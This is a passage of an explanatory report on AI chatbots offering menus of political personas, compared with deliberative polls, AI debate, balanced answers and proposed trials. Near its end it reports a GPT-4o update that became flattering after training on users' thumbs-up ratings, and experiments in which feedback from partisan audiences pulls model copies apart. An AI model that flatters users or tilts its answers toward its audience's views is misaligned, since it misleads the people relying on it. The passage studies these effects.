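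The researchers also recruited a representative sample of 200 people for three weekly sessions. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. People had been arguing about it for years, and may have heard all the arguments already.

### Moving the polls online

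Stanford researchers have also built a platform that runs deliberative polls by video without a human moderator. Its designers, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, report in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) that more than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. The software manages the speaker queue and the agenda, and privately encourages quiet members to speak. It can also suggest arguments the group has hardly discussed. Stanford FSI, a policy institute at the university, reports that 503 people in the United States and India used the platform in November 2025 to deliberate about AI agents.

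Gelauff and colleagues describe a trial in Finland that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the automated platform. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A trial in Nepal, which used audio only, had mostly similar results. Deliberation therefore seems to change people's views even when they have no human moderator or don't meet in person. The designers do think online participants lose something by not sharing meals and coffee breaks, where people often get to know each other.

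In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) took 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls and had Americans discuss them one-to-one with an AI model instead of with other participants. They used six models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and gave them no instructions to persuade anyone. A quarter of the 4,088 participants were in a control group that chatted about travel.

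On average, people's views tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. The control group's views did not follow this pattern, so the discussion seems to have caused the shift. An ordinary chatbot may therefore give people some of the same information and arguments as a deliberative poll.

But Democrats and Republicans didn't come closer together. In the original polls, the gap between them had narrowed by an average of 0.31 points on a 10-point scale. After the AI chats, it was effectively unchanged, at 0.03 points wider. The spread of opinion also grew slightly, though not significantly more than in the control group.

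This seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. But their tasks were mostly nonpolitical, and they grouped people by their leaning on each task, while Hewitt and colleagues grouped them by party. Hewitt and colleagues also hadn't planned to compare parties, so the comparison needs to be replicated.

If the result holds up, it suggests that an AI can move average opinion much as a deliberative poll does, but without reducing the division between parties. People in a deliberative poll hear each other's questions, but in a one-to-one chat each person chooses what to ask, so a Democrat and a Republican discussing the same proposal may have quite different conversations.

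### What a menu keeps and what it drops

A deliberative poll combines so many things that nobody can be sure which of them changes people's views. The organisers offer partial evidence from earlier polls that separated the briefing from the discussion, in which people who received only the briefing changed their opinions little or not at all.

The opposing arguments in a balanced briefing may cancel out, so a reader can learn a great deal from it and still end up with the same position. This could explain why briefings shifted opinions less than the messages in the AI persuasion trials, where 200 words arguing for one side moved people by about 7 points.

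The organisers of a deliberative poll decide who takes part, and participants don't choose their group or which arguments they hear. With a menu, users make these choices themselves. People who dislike the other side's arguments can skip them, and people who don't care about politics may never open the menu, however good its personas are.

A menu's conservative and progressive personas might together be fair to both sides, but most people would probably read only one. Showing everyone a neutral answer before the menu, or printing opposing answers side by side, would restore some of the balance. In a deliberative poll, a committee of people with opposing views also checks the briefing. A menu has no such committee, though a company could set one up to review its personas.

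Moderators in a poll have two main jobs. They make sure that everyone gets to speak, which a person alone with a chatbot doesn't need, and that the group covers the main arguments on each side. A persona doesn't do the second job because it argues for one side. The chatbot that hosts the persona could do this instead by telling Rosa which of the main arguments she hasn't heard yet, as the Stanford platform does for groups. This is more promising because automated moderation worked about as well as human moderation in the Finnish trial.

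The absence of other people may be the biggest loss when a menu of AI personas replaces a deliberative poll. Larry Diamond, one of the organisers of America in One Room, told Stanford News (2021) that participants "began to see one another as human beings". Their attitudes shifted as they learned how a policy would affect someone in their group. Rosa's progressive persona can describe a transgender teenager's experience, but Rosa knows she isn't hearing from the teenager's parent.

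Other people also give participants a reason to think carefully. Fishkin and colleagues point to research showing that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their views to others. A menu user doesn't have to justify her views, although a persona could ask her to. Meeting opponents isn't always enough, though. In Santoro and Broockman's experiments, political conversations had no significant effect on warmth toward opponents.

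AI might do more good by preparing people to talk to each other. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Some participants first thought through their views with a chatbot that didn't steer them toward any position. Their groups then had better discussions, by about 0.3 standard deviations, than groups that hadn't reflected or had reflected without AI. The benefit was greatest in groups that disagreed. Participants who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for dissenters and a better understanding of their reasoning. Since the chatbot offered no viewpoint, these results suggest that a menu could usefully include an option that only asks questions.

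Finally, a deliberative poll takes much more time than a chat. In Dallas, each of the five subjects had at least one 90-minute session in small groups and another with experts. That comes to at least 15 hours, or about 19 minutes for each proposal. Hewitt and colleagues' chats lasted ten minutes and covered about five proposals, so each proposal got around two minutes. Someone reading a single answer from a persona might spend about a minute on it.

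Unlike a deliberative poll, a menu is available whenever the question comes up again. The Dallas participants' policy views had largely reverted after ten months, so a few minutes with an opposing persona every week might do more in the long run than one intensive weekend. But that would only work if people kept using the menu, and most of the Fox News viewers who were paid to watch CNN stopped watching it when the payments ended.

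## Debates and side-by-side answers

A chatbot can show several viewpoints at once instead of offering a menu, so users don't have to choose to hear the other side. It can print separate answers side by side (as DepolarizingGPT does), stage a debate between two AIs, or cover both sides in a single answer. Researchers have tested debates and single answers that cover both sides more thoroughly than side-by-side answers.

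### Two AIs arguing, or one

AI safety researchers proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AIs that know more than they do. Two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person judges which is right. The researchers hope a false claim is harder to defend when an opponent can attack it.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on a subject where people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream beliefs about Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the participant could question them. In another 448, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side.

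The paper's breakdown of the single-adviser sessions lets readers separate those in which the adviser argued for the truth from those in which it didn't.

| What participants heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Two AIs debating | 63% | 70% |
| One AI, all sessions | 61% | 60% |
| One AI arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| One AI arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

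Debate did better than an adviser that was wrong about half the time, but much worse than one that was right. On these figures, a single adviser would match debate if it argued for the right answer about 70% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because people might listen differently to an adviser with a known record. Still, it suggests that debate limits the damage from a bad adviser but gives up some of the benefit of a good one.

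Debate raised accuracy by seven points in both groups. The single adviser lowered it by seven points among people with mainstream beliefs and raised it by five among sceptics. Accuracy was 15 points higher after debate than after a single adviser in the mainstream group, but only five points higher among sceptics, a difference that could be due to chance. After an adviser had argued for the wrong answer, 47% of sceptics' judgments were still correct, compared with 29% in the mainstream group. This may be because people who distrust official advice also distrust a confident chatbot.

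In the mainstream group, people went from wrong to right in about 15% of sessions, whether they heard a debate or a single adviser. But they went from right to wrong in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of sessions with one adviser.

People's confidence also became a better guide to whether they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Participants scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing one adviser, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying they were 50% sure.

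Debate most helped people who were unsure at the start. Their final accuracy was 77% after a debate and 56% after a single adviser. Based on Hart and colleagues' findings, these people may also be among the least likely to ask for both sides.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Their experiments involved 507 people and Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among people who read a debate and fell from 51% to 49% among those who heard one adviser. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may be a return to chance. In separate groups, people discussed the debate with one another after reading it, but the discussion did not improve their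 accuracy.

Carro and colleagues review earlier experiments on debate, which had mixed results. Debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Two personas may likewise add little if they only repeat arguments the user already knows.

These questions all had right answers, but people often use a viewpoint menu for questions about values. Just hearing both sides of those questions may not change people's positions much, judging by the results for the balanced model in Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment and for the Habermas Machine groups that only read one another's opinions.

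### Getting agreement without a menu

A user who asks an ordinary chatbot a one-sided question can get a one-sided answer. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies, with 9,906 people, on how this happens.

In one study, 768 people gave their beliefs about subjects such as caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, then wrote search terms to learn more. Depending on the subject, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way, as "caffeine health risks" does. The direction of the terms correlated weakly with people's existing beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). When 713 other people each chose a food or drink they were curious about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% of this second group said they had been trying to confirm what they believed, so most people whose search terms favoured their existing beliefs probably didn't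 realise it.

The next studies tested how narrow questions affect beliefs. The researchers randomly assigned people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". On all six subjects, the two groups' beliefs ended up 0.3 to 1.4 standard deviations apart. When another set of people saw identical results under different search terms, their beliefs didn't differ, so the phrases themselves weren't responsible.

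ChatGPT had a similar effect. Its answers to opposite questions left people about half a standard deviation apart in their views on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, even though each answer acknowledged the other side. This was GPT-3.5, an early version, and newer models may give broader answers.

The effect can extend from opinions to behavior. Dutch students who had searched for the benefits of caffeine were more likely to take home a caffeinated drink than those who had searched for its risks (52% compared with 36%).

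In another study, 751 people rated their beliefs about caffeine before and after searching. Half used their own search terms and half used a broad search, "caffeine health benefits and risks". Both kinds of search brought people's beliefs closer together, the broad one slightly more. For every point that separated two people beforehand, 0.64 points remained after they used their own terms and 0.55 after the broad search.

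Asking users to correct for their own habits had limited success. A second search didn't weaken the link between old and new beliefs, but asking people in advance to imagine the results of the opposite search reduced the difference between groups from 1.7 points to 0.9.

One experiment broadened a chatbot's answers without requiring anything of users. Its 793 participants asked the chatbot how age affects mental abilities. One version gave the most relevant answer to the question as typed, and the other gave a balanced answer with several perspectives. Both kept to about 250 words. People who got the broad answer viewed ageing minds more favourably than the others did, by about 0.6 points, and found their answers just as useful and relevant. The researchers take this as a sign that broad answers lead people to update their beliefs, but it doesn't show that the new beliefs were more accurate.

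Leung and Urminsky mostly avoided partisan subjects, and they expect broad answers to do less when people are determined not to change their minds.

These results weaken the claim that users would hear much more of the other side without a menu. Rosa could ask a chatbot to list the dangers of puberty blockers and get a full page that agrees with her, without opening a conservative persona. But the weak correlations suggest that people's questions lean only a little toward their own side on average, less than a request for a conservative persona would.

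### Chatbots with several voices

Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, tested a chatbot on people who might be expected to reject it. The chatbot, Infobot, offered eight headlines about climate change in random order. Four supported climate action and four opposed it, some by alleging a secret agenda. Users had to open at least four and read a summary of each.

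The first study compared 84 Americans who believed in many conspiracy theories with 93 who believed in few. The believers trusted Infobot more, rating it 5.5 out of 7 compared with 4.4, although the researchers had expected them to trust it less. They were also keener to use such a chatbot again. A second study, which recruited 23 people who believed in climate conspiracies and 35 who did not, found the same pattern.

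In the first study, believers and non-believers opened almost the same mix of articles. Mainstream articles made up 55% of believers' choices and 57% of non-believers'. But believers spent less time than non-believers on three of the four mainstream articles. They read one of these for an average of 13 seconds, compared with 30 for non-believers. Believers also spent less time on one of the four alternative articles, so impatience may explain part of the difference.

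Believers and non-believers in the first study were about equally likely to accept that people cause global warming, so the mainstream articles may not have challenged the believers much. Believers were also younger on average, which could have made them fonder of chatbots. The second study dealt with the first of these problems but was small. Neither study measured whether anyone's beliefs changed or included a one-sided chatbot for comparison. The studies are mainly evidence that people who distrust mainstream news will accept a tool that shows it alongside the alternatives.

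Chatbots that give voting advice have to cover several parties, so they are a natural place to try answers with more than two viewpoints. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users found such a chatbot helpful for getting an overview of party platforms. Some worried that it echoed their own opinions, while others said its counterarguments had made them more open-minded. Users who placed themselves further to the right were more likely to see bias in the chatbot, so covering several parties doesn't guarantee that all their supporters will find the answers fair.

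With more than two voices, users may also consider how many take each side. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, had 127 people in the UK and US chat with three AI agents at once. In one group, all three agents argued against the participant's opinion. In another, one argued against it and two agreed. The third group also started with one opponent and two supporters, but the supporters changed sides during the conversation.

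On factual statements, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and least when only one did. Their confidence also rose faster when all three opposed them. When agents who had supported them changed sides, their confidence rose later but ended higher than when one agent opposed them throughout. On questions of value, all these differences were smaller and less consistent.

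All three agents ran on GPT-4o, so their agreement wasn't independent confirmation. But three opponents also make more arguments than one, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of hearing more arguments from the effect of being outnumbered. Some participants dismissed the agents on their own side as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously.

If a chatbot's panel of personas has one conservative and four different kinds of progressive, the progressive position may look like a consensus even if each answer is fair. The personas in Hall's prototype also all use the same model, and telling users this in a label might discourage them from treating agreement between personas as extra evidence.

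*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest case for showing several personas together. They argue that a single polished answer encourages people to stop thinking, hides political slant and flattens cultural differences, and that visible disagreement could help with all three. Their proposal includes a mock-up in which a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher answer in parallel. They acknowledge that most work on AI with plural viewpoints relies on automated scores or expert ratings, so researchers know very little about how people would use such an interface over months. For example, users might learn to predict the Skeptic's objections and stop reading them.

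### What showing both sides costs

Two full answers take twice as long to read as one. The broad chatbot in Leung and Urminsky's experiment avoided this by fitting several perspectives into the usual length, which left less space for each. Ghosh and colleagues suggest having one main voice and offering dissent when the user asks for it. That keeps the answer short, but the user again has to ask for the other side, which is the problem side-by-side answers are supposed to solve.

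The more serious problem is false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally well supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Infobot did this deliberately, giving arguments against climate action as many headlines as arguments for it. In an interview for *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers* (Dolan, 2026), Dubey acknowledged that "'balance' on issues like climate change is not a neutral act in itself". The equal treatment that may have earned conspiracy believers' trust could also make fringe claims look respectable.

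False balance may do most of its harm by failing to correct people who are already wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, one side was always wrong. Among mainstream participants who started with the right answer, about 13% switched to the wrong one after a debate. But 9% also switched after hearing a single adviser argue for the right answer, so hearing the false side did little extra damage. The difference was much larger for people who started out wrong. Debate corrected about 43% of them, while a single adviser arguing for the truth corrected 78%, though the second figure comes from only 40 sessions.

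A chatbot could reduce this harm by answering the factual question first and then explaining why some people disagree. On climate change, it could say that human emissions cause warming and then present opposing views on what governments should do. Someone still has to decide which facts are settled, and users who distrust that decision may stop listening, as some of Infobot's admirers might have done.

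Choosing which two views to display is also a political decision. A conservative answer and a progressive one leave out people who would restrict puberty blockers but allow hormones, or who think the law should leave the decision to doctors. The pair also determines what looks moderate. If a designer pairs a mild restriction with no restriction, Rosa's view looks more extreme than it would beside a total ban. More columns would help, but they would also mean more reading and more chances to create a false majority.

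Finally, users can skip the side they don't like, even when both are visible. Rosa can read the conservative column and ignore the other, much as some of Infobot's users may have hurried through articles they disagreed with. Alternating between the two sides makes this harder. Leung and Urminsky tried this in a search engine, mixing results for the user's own search term with results for a broader one. People who saw the mixed list ended up with different beliefs from people who saw only the narrow results, and found the list about as useful. A chatbot could similarly present one argument at a time, with the reply directly underneath.

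### When side-by-side answers suit better than a choice

Side-by-side answers suit factual questions on which informed people still disagree. Suppose Rosa wants to know how puberty blockers affect mental health years later. If she picks one persona, she has no easy way to tell whether it is right. Two personas that respond to each other's evidence would protect her better against a wrong answer, especially if she hasn't made up her mind. If the evidence clearly favours one answer, a chatbot that gives that answer would serve her better.

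Side-by-side answers also suit quick questions about a policy with two main camps, such as whether the minimum wage should rise. The user probably won't open two personas in turn, but may well read a paragraph from each side. The format can also help with one-sided questions. When someone asks only about a policy's dangers, the chatbot can answer as asked and add the main benefits in a few lines, unless the user has said they want only one side.

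A choice of persona is better than a debate or side-by-side answers when the user wants one outlook in depth. A student preparing for a debate needs the full case for one side, and someone trying to understand progressives may want to question a progressive persona without hearing conservative replies. It is also better when a question has many serious answers, which would be hard to read side by side on a phone. Libertarians, socialists, religious conservatives and Greens, for example, might all disagree about what the state owes to families.

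## Combining what people choose with what it does to them

A menu lets each user decide which view to read, whereas side-by-side answers show everyone both. The menu's effect therefore depends on how many people choose each persona and how that persona changes the people who choose it. Most persuasion trials measure neither. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, randomly assigned the issue, the model and the style of argument, and participants could not choose which side they heard.

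Averages from such trials can mislead, because people who would choose a source may react to it differently from everyone else. Suppose an opposing persona moves the average person four points toward its view. The people who would choose to open it might be unusually open-minded and move eight points, or they might be looking for mistakes and not move at all. A trial that assigns everyone to the persona could produce the same four-point average in either case.

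Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found a similar difference outside politics. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them one or the other. Only people who had preferred the AI rated its support above a human's.

### Letting some people choose

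Medical researchers have long had the same problem with patients who prefer one treatment to another. *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) describes one solution, which is to divide people at random into three groups. One group gets the first treatment, another gets the second, and people in the third choose between them.

With only two options, comparing a free-choice group with an assigned group is enough to work out how each kind of person reacts. Suppose 75% of the free-choice group pick a like-minded persona and average 8 on a ten-point scale afterward, while everyone assigned to that persona averages 7.8. Because the groups were formed at random, about 75% of the assigned group would also have picked the persona, and they should also average 8. The other 25% must then average 7.2, because 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 7.2 = 7.8. With three options, the 7.2 would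 mix people who wanted the second option with people who wanted the third, so researchers also have to ask people which option they prefer.

De Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the Enemy*, did this with 7,298 Americans:

1. They asked everyone which of three sources they would choose to read: Fox News, the liberal network MSNBC, or the Food Network, which offered articles about grocery shopping.
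2. Participants answered unrelated questions, to make the first answer less likely to influence what they did next.
3. A random half chose a source and read its article. The researchers assigned the other half a source at random.
4. Everyone answered ten questions about marijuana policy, which the researchers combined into a scale from 0 (most permissive) to 1 (most restrictive).

The Fox and MSNBC articles were nearly identical except that one opposed legalising marijuana and the other supported it. In the free-choice half, people who read Fox ended up 0.16 more restrictive than people who read MSNBC. The articles can explain only a little of this difference. In the assigned half, reading Fox instead of MSNBC made people who preferred Fox 0.035 more restrictive and people who preferred MSNBC 0.018 more restrictive, though the second effect could be chance. The researchers calculated that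 if each side had read the other's article, the difference would have shrunk from 0.16 to 0.10.

That is encouraging for anyone who wants people to read the other side, but we can't infer from it what a menu would do, because the figure of 0.035 compares a like-minded article with an opposing one. Fox may have pushed these readers outward, MSNBC may have pulled them back, or both. A menu on which most people choose their own side would widen the gap in the first case and slightly narrow it in the second.

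People who preferred the Food Network moved by 0.04, at least as much as the others. They made up about 30% of the half who were free to choose, and when the researchers offered several entertainment options in a pretest, a large majority chose entertainment. Trials that assign everyone to a political persona include many people like this, who would probably never open a political persona on an optional menu.

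The results also depend on people knowing what they would choose. Between 81% and 84% of the free-choice half read the source they had earlier said they preferred. The effects are so small that if average opinions differed by just 0.01 between people who state a preference and people who act on it, the researchers could no longer rule out that the articles had no effect on the entertainment group.

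### When browsing records give a different answer

Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues, in *Media Measurement Matters*, repeated the experiment in February 2018 with articles on education policy. For most of their 3,513 participants, they also had records of the websites each person had visited in the previous month. They scored each news site by the politics of the Facebook users who shared its links, then sorted participants by the average score of the sites they had visited.

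| How the researchers sorted people | Effect of a like-minded article | Effect of an opposing article |
|---|---|---|
| By the source they said they preferred | None detectable | Small shift toward the article's side |
| By all the news sites they had visited | Shift further toward their own side | None detectable |
| By the hard news they had read | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |

These effects compare each political article with the grocery articles, so they show separately how much the like-minded article makes views more extreme and how much the opposing one moderates them. When people are grouped by stated preference, only the opposing article seems to have an effect, which favours menus, but when they are grouped by browsing record, only the like-minded article seems to, which favours the critics of menus. But the half of participants who were assigned an article numbered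 only 1,757, and several of the differences could be due to chance.

The conflict may be partly because people use survey answers to show which side they are on. Someone who names Fox may read all sorts of news. Only 64% of the participants with the most conservative browsing said they preferred Fox. A user's first choice of a conservative persona may be more like a survey answer, and months of using it more like a browsing record. If so, a short trial of a menu could give a more hopeful result than a long one.

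### The formula

For any group of users, such as liberals, the effect of a menu is:

effect of menu = sum over personas of (share who choose it × its effect on those who choose it) − effect of the neutral default

The shares that He and colleagues found can illustrate this. When people had to choose between two fact-checking bots, 88.8% of liberals and 64.2% of conservatives chose the like-minded one. The study measured trust in headlines, not political positions, so the effects here are hypothetical. Suppose that, relative to the neutral default, a like-minded bot pushes its users *s* points further out and an opposing bot pulls its users *c* points back.

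- Liberals move outward by 0.888*s* − 0.112*c*.
- Conservatives move outward by 0.642*s* − 0.358*c*.
- The gap between them changes by the total, 1.53*s* − 0.47*c*.

The gap narrows only if *c* is more than about 3.3 times *s*. If *s* is 1 and *c* is 2, the gap widens by about 0.6 points even though the opposing bot has twice the effect, because so few people choose that bot. If everyone read both answers and the effects added up, each side would move by *s* − *c*, so the gap would narrow whenever *c* exceeded *s*. In this example, it would shrink by 2 points.

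Existing trials give ratios on both sides of 3.3. Rathje and colleagues found that a validating chatbot made views about 2.7 points more extreme, and Hackenburg and colleagues' AIs moved people who disagreed with them by 15.2 points. The resulting ratio of 5.7 would narrow the gap by about 3 points, but it compares a brief, agreeable chat with a determined attempt to persuade. In Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of model argued for and against people's own parties. If half the conversations were of each kind, the effects were roughly 14 percentage points for arguments supporting people's parties and 8 for arguments against them. That ratio of 0.6 would widen the gap considerably.

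Fisher and colleagues compared both kinds of slanted chatbot with a neutral one, as the formula requires. The effects are in log-odds, which measure how much more likely a shift became. On subjects that conservatives usually favour, such as covenant marriage, the like-minded chatbot moved Democrats further towards their own side by 0.85 and Republicans by 0.19, while the opposing one moved them the other way by 0.98 and 0.79. Using the shares from He and colleagues, the gap between the parties would widen by 0.48. If everyone had used both chatbots, it would have narrowed by 0.73. On subjects that liberals usually favour, it would widen in both cases. This calculation is rough because the researchers analysed each party separately and the 0.19 effect could easily be zero.

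All these effects come from people who had no choice, but the formula requires effects on people who did choose. Suppose a trial that assigns everyone a persona finds that *c* is 4 times *s*, which suggests that the menu would narrow the gap. If the people who would choose the opposing persona move by only 2 times *s*, the menu widens the gap instead.

### What changes the verdict

A neutral option changes the menu's effect only by drawing users away from the other options. If it attracts half of every kind of user, the menu's effect halves but the threshold stays at 3.3. The threshold changes if the neutral option appeals more to one kind of user. For example, if conservatives who chose the left-leaning bot for its reliability switched to a neutral option, fewer conservatives would hear the other side.

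The conclusion also changes if the alternative to a menu is silent personalization, which pushes both groups away from the center. The table shows the result when this personalization is half as strong as a like-minded persona and when it is equally strong.

| Situation | Change in the gap | Narrows if |
|---|---|---|
| Two personas, compared with a neutral default | 1.53*s* − 0.47*c* | *c* > 3.3*s* |
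| Neutral option attracts half of those who would pick a like-minded persona | 0.77*s* − 0.47*c* | *c* > 1.6*s* |
| Neutral option attracts half of those who would pick an opposing persona | 1.53*s* − 0.24*c* | *c* > 6.5*s* |
| Two personas, compared with half-strength silent personalization | 0.53*s* − 0.47*c* | *c* > 1.1*s* |
| Two personas, compared with full-strength silent personalization | −0.47*s* − 0.47*c* | Always |

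The menu does better than full-strength silent personalization because it lets some people hear the other side. Even if opposing personas had no effect, the menu would still do better if silent personalization were more than about 77% as strong as a like-minded persona. The Princeton audit suggests that memory alone leaves current products far below that level, but they could get closer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that AI systems could correctly place users on a political scale from the users' stated opinions.

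The formula also works for knowledge, and its result can differ from the one for positions. Suppose a neutral answer teaches people two of their opponents' reasons, an opposing persona teaches four, and a like-minded persona teaches none. With the same shares, liberals on a menu would learn an average of 0.45 reasons and conservatives 1.43, both fewer than the two they would learn from the neutral default. If everyone read the neutral answer first and the opposing persona's four reasons were all new, liberals would learn an average of 0.45 more reasons than from the neutral answer alone, and conservatives 1.43 more.

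### The missing trial

No known trial gives people a full viewpoint menu and follows their beliefs over time. A company could run one with its existing tools. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) describes an experiment in which the chatbot platform Agnes AI randomly gave 9,586 new users either a warm persona or a more neutral, task-focused one. Each user kept the same persona for 18 days. To create the personas, the company changed only the model's instructions.

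A menu trial would start by surveying people's views and asking whether they want a conservative, progressive or neutral persona. If the answer has no consequences, people have no particular reason to answer truthfully, as *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* points out. In *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs*, Kaji (2026) proposes a lottery that favours the option people name. They might have a 40% chance of getting the persona they name and a 30% chance of getting each of the others, so naming anything but their true favourite would only reduce their chance of getting it. However, no such lottery can reliably reveal people's second choice, so researchers couldn't use the trial to predict what people would pick if a company removed a persona.

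The researchers would then divide people at random into five groups.

| Group | What users get |
|---|---|
| Neutral default | A balanced answer every time |
| Silent personalization | Answers tilted, without a label, toward the views the chatbot infers |
| Menu in advance | A persona they choose at the start and can change at any time |
| Menu after a neutral answer | A balanced answer, then an invitation to open a persona |
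| Assigned persona | A conservative, progressive or neutral persona, drawn by the lottery |

Comparing the first four groups would show each menu's overall effect without needing the formula. The last group would show why the effect occurred, including how people who wanted a given persona react when they get it and when they don't. People in the silent personalization group would have to agree beforehand that the answers they received might be slanted. Fisher and colleagues told participants about the bias only afterwards, and let them withdraw.

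People in the assigned group might not stick with their persona, since they could just tell it to answer from a different outlook. Kaji proves that with three or more options and this kind of switching, ordinary random assignment can't show the effect of one option compared with another for any fixed group of people, even under several common assumptions about how people switch. The proposed remedy is to let people who reject their assigned option switch only to the favourite they named. For people with the same favourite, the effect is then:

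(average outcome when assigned the favourite − average outcome when assigned another option) ÷ share who accept the other option

Suppose people who want the conservative persona average 7.6 on a ten-point scale if they are assigned it and 7.2 if they are assigned the neutral one. If 80% of those assigned the neutral persona keep it, the conservative persona's effect on people who would keep the neutral one is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 points. The other 20% end up with the conservative persona under either assignment, so they don't contribute to the difference. A company could enforce the assigned persona in its own app but couldn't stop people from using another company's app.

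The trial would have to be large because the people who matter most to the case for menus are scarce. If the assigned group had 5,000 people, 40% of them were liberals and 11% of those liberals wanted the conservative persona, there would be only about 220 people to divide among three personas.

The study should also last at least three months, with a further survey three months after the personas are withdrawn. Some users will try every persona in the first week and then settle on one, and others will forget what they picked. Choices can change with experience. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, talking to an AI made people more willing to choose an AI again, whether or not they had wanted one at first. So the researchers should record choices every week and offer the assigned group a free choice at the end, to see whether people who had to use an opposing persona come to want it.

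Some menu users could try unlabelled answers before choosing a persona. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used this method for conversational styles. Participants talked to sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of an AI, labelled only A, B and C, then picked one. Using it for personas would show how much people's choices depend on the persona's name and how much on its answers.

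Every month, the surveys should measure people's positions, certainty, factual knowledge and hostility, and how many of their opponents' reasons they can give. The surveys should also record people's reactions to new articles from each side, since Sharma and colleagues found that these reactions can change while positions stay the same.

The critics would be right if the menu groups ended up further apart or more certain than the neutral-default group, and no better at explaining their opponents' reasons. In the assigned group, people who wanted a like-minded persona should then have become more extreme when they got it than when they got the neutral one. If they did not, the menu may have affected people in some other way, such as by making them think of themselves as members of a side.

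Supporters would be right if people in the menu groups understood their opponents better than people in the neutral-default group did, without a wider gap or more hostility. If a menu did better than silent personalization but not better than the neutral default, that would support Hall's argument against secretly tailoring answers, but a company with a good neutral default would have no reason to replace it. If the only menu that did well was the one shown after a neutral answer, the layout would matter more than the choice of personas.

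The menu could also widen the gap while improving understanding, and both sides could then claim that the result supports them. To prevent this, they should agree before the trial on which outcome matters most and how large a change would count. Two points on a 100-point scale might be a reasonable minimum for the gap, since Rathje and colleagues found a slightly larger shift in extremity after a single conversation.

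## How users' choices can push AI models apart

A trial can keep its personas fixed while people choose among them, but companies keep retraining the models they sell, partly on users' reactions to the answers. If conservatives and progressives choose different models, retraining may adapt each model to the group that uses it. The models would then drift apart, giving each group more reason to keep choosing its own. Törnberg and colleagues fear this process, which they call the "centrifugal alignment spiral".

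The spiral depends on three conditions. First, politics has to influence which model people choose, as it did in Heseltine and colleagues' experiment with Grok and Claude. Second, feedback from a model's users has to have a lasting effect on its answers, including its answers to questions that nobody rated. Third, the resulting differences between models have to be large enough to affect which model people choose next.

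Companies train models on users' reactions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks this signal probably made the model more flattering, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) proposes a similar method based on the heart emojis that people attach to answers. If a model's users mostly share one outlook, most of its feedback will reflect that outlook, even though neither method sorts users by their politics.

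### Training copies of a model on opposite audiences

Törnberg and colleagues tested whether such feedback could pull identical models apart. They made two copies of the same model and trained one on feedback from a simulated audience that was 90% Democratic, and the other on feedback from one that was 90% Republican. To simulate the audiences, they used OpinionQA, a set of Pew survey questions with a record of how each party's supporters answered. The training worked like this:

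1. The original model wrote eight answers to each of 500 questions. Each answer had to pick one of the survey's options.
2. The researchers simulated 50 users per question for each copy, in the proportions of that copy's audience.
3. Each simulated user preferred an answer whose option was the most popular with their party, and rejected one whose option was the least popular.
4. The researchers adjusted the copy to make the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, a technique called direct preference optimization.

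Both copies learned from the same questions and the same eight answers, so only the politics of the feedback differed. The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree widely. They repeated the whole process five times for each of three models. For two of the models, they also tried training with half as many passes through the data and smaller adjustments.

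| Model | Questions on which the copies disagreed | After gentler training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | – |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% |

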